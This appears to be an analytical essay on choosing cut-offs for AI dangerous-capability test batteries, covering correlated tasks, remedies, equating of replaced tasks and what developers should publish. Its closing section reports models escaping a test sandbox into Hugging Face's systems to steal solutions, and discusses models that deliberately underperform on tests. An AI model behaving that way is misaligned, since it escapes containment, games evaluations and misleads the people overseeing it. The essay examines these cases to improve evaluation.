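A correlation of 0.4 within families multiplies both variances by 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8. The borderline model's standard deviation rises to 3.29, the limit falls to 7.09 and *k* is 7. The rule then flags about 26% of safe models.

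Adding a correlation of 0.1 between tasks in different families multiplies the original variances by 1 + 0.8 + 21 × 0.1 = 3.9. The limit is now 12.5 − 7.96 = 4.54, so *k* is 4, which is below the safe model's average score. The rule flags about 63% of safe models. The weak correlation between families adds more to the variances than the strong one within families because it applies to 252 pairs of tasks rather than 24.

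Readers can check these figures without the bell curve. For independent tasks, the binomial distribution gives exact answers. For correlated tasks, one beta distribution can model each family's success rate, and a second can model the luck that all the families share.

| Correlation | Cut-off | Misses, bell curve | Misses, checked | False alarms, bell curve | False alarms, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
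| None | 8 | 3.3% | 3.2% | 8% | 9% |
| 0.4 within families | 7 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 26% | 25% |
| 0.4 within, 0.1 between | 4 | 3.9% | 3.8% | 63% | 56% |

The cut-off is the same either way in all three cases, and raising it by one would break the 5% limit. The false alarm rate in the last row is less accurate, because the bell curve puts nearly 9% of the safe model's scores below zero.

Both methods assume that luck varies smoothly from one model to the next. If one borderline model in eleven cannot operate the shared tool at all, and the others pass 55% of tasks, the average pass rate is still 0.5 and the tool produces the same correlation of 0.1 between families. But 9% of borderline models then score zero, so the only rule that misses fewer than 5% of them is one that flags every model.

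The calculation also treats the experts' sum as exact. If the borderline model's true average is 11 passes instead of 12, a cut-off of 7 misses about 8.5% of borderline models instead of 4.7%. A developer that wanted to allow for an error of that size would have to lower the cut-off to 6, which would flag about 40% of safe models.

### Why the shared tool defeats every cut-off

With the shared tool, the developer can meet either of its limits but not both.

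| Cut-off | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 63% |
| 5 | 6% | 53% |
| 6 | 9% | 43% |
| 7 | 13% | 33% |
| 8 | 18% | 24% |

Only cut-offs of 4 or below keep misses under 5%, and only cut-offs of 8 or above keep false alarms under 30%, so no cut-off meets both limits and the developer has to change the test. The checked false alarm rate of 56% at a cut-off of 4 leads to the same conclusion.

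### Comparing the remedies

The next table starts from the battery with the shared tool. Each row shows the highest cut-off that keeps misses under 5%, as calculated from the bell curve.

| Change | Cut-off | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 24 | 63% |
| Twice as many families, same tool | 10 of 48 | 51% |
| Four times as many families, same tool | 21 of 96 | 46% |
| Ten attempts per task, averaged | 4.6 of 24 | 53% |
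| Tools varied so that families are unrelated | 7 of 24 | 26% |
| Varied tools and twice as many families | 16 of 48 | 6% |
| Tasks that the safe model passes only 5% of the time | 4 of 24 | 14% |
| A second-stage exercise for flagged models | 4 of 24, then the exercise | 13% |

Adding families helps little if they all depend on the same tool. Even with an unlimited number, the false-alarm rate would be about 38%, or 34% under the beta model. Varying the tools works better and probably takes less work than writing 72 new tasks. Once the families are unrelated, doubling their number is very effective.

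Running more attempts at each task helps least. The figure of 53% is based on the assumption that the results of two attempts at the same task are no more alike than those of attempts at two tasks in the same family. In METR's data, repeated attempts at a task usually had the same result, so the real gain would be smaller. In an example protocol for testing autonomous capabilities, METR recommends rerunning all the tasks until the 95% interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early, and otherwise treating the model as above the threshold. That is a sensible default, but rerunning the tasks can make the interval very narrow while the tool still distorts every score.

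Better-chosen tasks help a lot if a developer can find them. The 14% in the table requires tasks that the borderline model still passes half the time but the safe model almost never passes. Simply making tasks harder lowers both rates. If they fall to 0.4 and 0.1, the cut-off drops to 2 and, by the beta calculation, the rule still flags about half of safe models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a search that makes requests harder until a given model passes about half the time. A developer could use a similar search to generate candidate tasks, but the search would need the borderline model's success rate, and the developer has no such model to run.

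In the second stage, flagged models attempt a longer and more realistic exercise, perhaps with experts helping them past minor obstacles. The table assumes that this exercise misses 1% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, and that luck in the two stages is unrelated. Together, the two stages then miss 4.9% of dangerous models and wrongly flag about 13% of safe ones (20% of the 63% flagged in the first stage). If the exercise used the same tool as the first stage, a safe model that had been lucky once would probably be lucky again.

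METR expected developers to respond to a high score in much this way, by pausing to build a more thorough evaluation before taking expensive precautions. It also warned that a company under pressure could design the new test to get the result it wanted. The developer should therefore build the second stage, and set its pass mark, before anyone sees a score from the first.

The developer gives each family different tools and tests a few models on two versions of the battery to check that the shared luck has gone. It fixes the cut-off at 7 and builds the second-stage exercise. It also records in advance how many attempts it will make, how it will count refusals and how it will handle a broken task. If the test ends early, the developer will treat the model as flagged.

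### Replacing tasks without moving the standard

The battery will not last long, because some tasks leak and others saturate, meaning that every new model passes them. The developer has to replace saturated tasks, but saturation alone is no reason to raise the cut-off. The borderline model is defined by what it can do on real networks, and that doesn't change when other models improve.

If one family leaks and the developer removes it without replacing it, 21 tasks remain. A cut-off of 6 would then miss 5.2% of borderline models, so the developer has to use 5, and false alarms rise from 26% to 45%. Having spare families that the experts rated in advance would avoid this.

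Exam boards replace questions all the time, and they use a procedure called equating to keep a given score equally hard to reach. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, gives an example with two versions of a 100-question test that share 20 questions. One group averages 72 on the first version, and another group averages 77 on the second. That could mean the second group is better or its version is easier. On the shared questions, however, the second group scores 75% and the first only 65%. A group that is ten points better on the same questions but only five points better overall probably had the harder version. (Kolen notes that a full equating method could reach a different conclusion.)

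Shared questions like these are called anchors. Suppose the developer replaces three families in the hacking battery, nine tasks in all, and keeps the other 15 tasks as anchors. Earlier models passed 40% of the anchors and 40% of the retired tasks. Newer models pass 80% of the anchors but only 70% of the new tasks, so the new tasks seem harder than the old ones.

How much harder the new tasks are for the borderline model depends on the scale on which the gap is constant. If the gap is ten percentage points for every model, the borderline model passes 40% of the new tasks instead of 50%. That means 0.9 fewer passes on average, and the cut-off falls from 7 to 6. If the gap is constant in log-odds, as item response theory assumes, the borderline model passes 37% of the new tasks. That means 1.2 fewer passes on average, and the cut-off falls to 5. These results don't show which assumption is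 right.

AI benchmarks show the same ambiguity. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on its harder successor. The slope was 0.98 on the log-odds scale, so the new test looked uniformly harder, but it was 1.31 in plain percentages. Costa also compared two versions of METR's time-horizon test on the seven models that had taken both. The slope was 1.21 on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so the revision did more than shift every model by the same factor. A developer would need roughly 23 to 31 models that had taken both versions to detect a 10% departure from a pure shift.

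#### Models that improve everywhere

Equating works best when the two groups of test takers are similar. Kolen warns that when they differ substantially, the assumptions of equating are especially hard to meet, and the error can be so large that it is better not to equate at all. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists six requirements, including that both versions measure the same thing with equal and high reliability, and that the conversion is the same whichever group supplies the data. Moses describes the requirements as ideals that real tests rarely meet in full.

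Two generations of AI models differ far more in ability than two years of exam candidates. If the newer models pass nearly all the anchors, the anchors can't measure how much better they have become. The developer will then attribute some of their success on the new tasks to those tasks being easy and wrongly raise the cut-off, which causes misses. Leaked anchors have the opposite effect. They make the newer models look better than they are, so the new tasks look harder than they are, and the developer lowers the cut-off, which causes false alarms.

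Anchors also need to resemble the whole battery, which Kolen describes as being a "mini version" of the test. He shows that two equally good groups can look unequal if the anchors overrepresent what one group does well. AI training can easily create this problem, for example by improving exploit-writing faster than stealth. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses benchmarks to build a price index for AI services, found that six of the nine testable anchor benchmarks behaved differently for models from different years.

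Replacing tasks, even carefully, can change which side of the cut-off a model near it falls on. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models using the half of each benchmark's questions that least favoured any one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen. Overall rankings barely changed, but on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point swapped places. With random halves of similar difficulty, 11% to 25% did. The fifth benchmark showed no difference between the selected and random halves.

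AI developers have one advantage over exam boards. Kolen notes that giving the same people both versions of a test doubles the testing time and lets fatigue or practice affect the results. A frozen model doesn't get tired or remember the first version, so a developer can run its old models on both the retired tasks and the new ones and compare the two sets directly. The difficulty is having enough models. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues kept scores comparable to within two or three percentage points as they added benchmarks to a suite, but they used 100 anchor questions per benchmark. On one of their two suites, the results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at about 100.

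METR's protocol avoids equating by sorting tasks into levels by how long they take a person and giving each level a fixed weight. New tasks then shouldn't change a model's expected score, even if they are easier on average than the old ones. But this relies on human time as a measure of difficulty, which METR calls "not a great metric" of difficulty for models.

With 15 anchors and a dozen models, equating works better as a check on the cut-off than as its source. The developer can ask its panel to rate the new tasks mixed in with the old ones, without saying which are which, and calculate a cut-off from those ratings. If equating gives a different cut-off, the developer should use the lower of the two until it knows why they differ.

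It should also track how often it uses each task. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (von Davier, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Duolingo English Test monitors its most exposed questions and estimates how many separate tests it could assemble before content repeats. Leaks are more serious for AI evaluations because an answer that gets into training data can reach every later model.

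### What outsiders need to check the rule

An outsider who wants to recalculate the error rates needs more than the score and the cut-off. Before the test, the developer should publish:

- the claim, the description of the borderline model, and what will happen to a flagged model;
- the number of tasks, the cut-off, and the limits on misses and false alarms;
- which tasks belong to which family, and which tools or environments they share;
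- the raters' estimates for each task, and the safe model's results;
- the range of correlations considered, with the calculation that led from them to the cut-off;
- the number of attempts, the token budget, and the rules for grading, refusals, broken tasks and unfinished tests;
- the second-stage test and its own pass mark, if there is one.

Afterwards it should add the result of every attempt at every task, and a log of each task it has replaced, with the anchor results and the old and new cut-offs. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results question by question because an average doesn't show whether individual questions work, or whether the test measures the intended skill or something incidental, such as formatting or leaked answers. People outside the company also need task-level results to estimate the correlation within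 families.

The STREAM standard covers much of this list, including whether the developer registered in advance what would prove its conclusion wrong. Its summary checklist has no item on correlation between tasks, though that correlation moves the cut-off from 8 to 4 in this example.

Some of the details would help attackers or spoil the test. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the developer's report. The developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed tasks so the body could later confirm that nobody had changed them.

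### Errors that no cut-off repairs

All the error rates so far assume that dangerous models do better on the tasks than safe ones. Suppose one dangerous model in five is dangerous in a way that the battery doesn't test, and scores like a safe model. With a cut-off of 7, the rule misses 74% of those models and about 19% of dangerous models overall. A lower cut-off would catch more of the models that score like safe ones, but it would flag the same share of safe models.

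Recent evidence from biology shows a gap between tasks and threats. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. A battery of written protocols would have shown a large increase in capability that the laboratory trial did not find. The trial doesn't prove that the models gave no help, and it is weak evidence about newer models, but no choice of *k* on the written tasks could settle whether models help people do the laboratory work.

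Leaked answers can quickly make a pass count unreliable. If a safe model has seen the solutions to two of the eight families, it passes those six tasks and needs only one more pass from the other 18 to reach 7, so the rule flags it 93% of the time. Raising the cut-off to 10 would allow for the leak, but the rule would then miss 22% of borderline models that had not seen the answers, and the developer often won't know which models have seen them.

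Models can also obtain the answers during the test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to CSIS, they took test solutions that helped them cheat. Those passes were useless as scores, but the break-in was better evidence of hacking ability than the tasks could have provided, because it included lateral movement through a real company's systems. A rule that only counts passes would have left that evidence out.

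A model that recognises a test and underperforms is the hardest case, because the results may not show it. If one borderline model in twenty deliberately stays below whatever cut-off the developer sets, misses rise from 4.7% to 9.5%, and no positive cut-off brings them below 5%. The one-in-twenty rate is a guess, because OpenAI's evidence from GPT-6 Astra comes from a model that had been told to underperform. According to a worked safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), this possibility leaves an "unmeasurable error" in every statement about what a system can do. The safety case relies instead on protections that don't depend on the capability score, such as checks on the code an AI agent produces.
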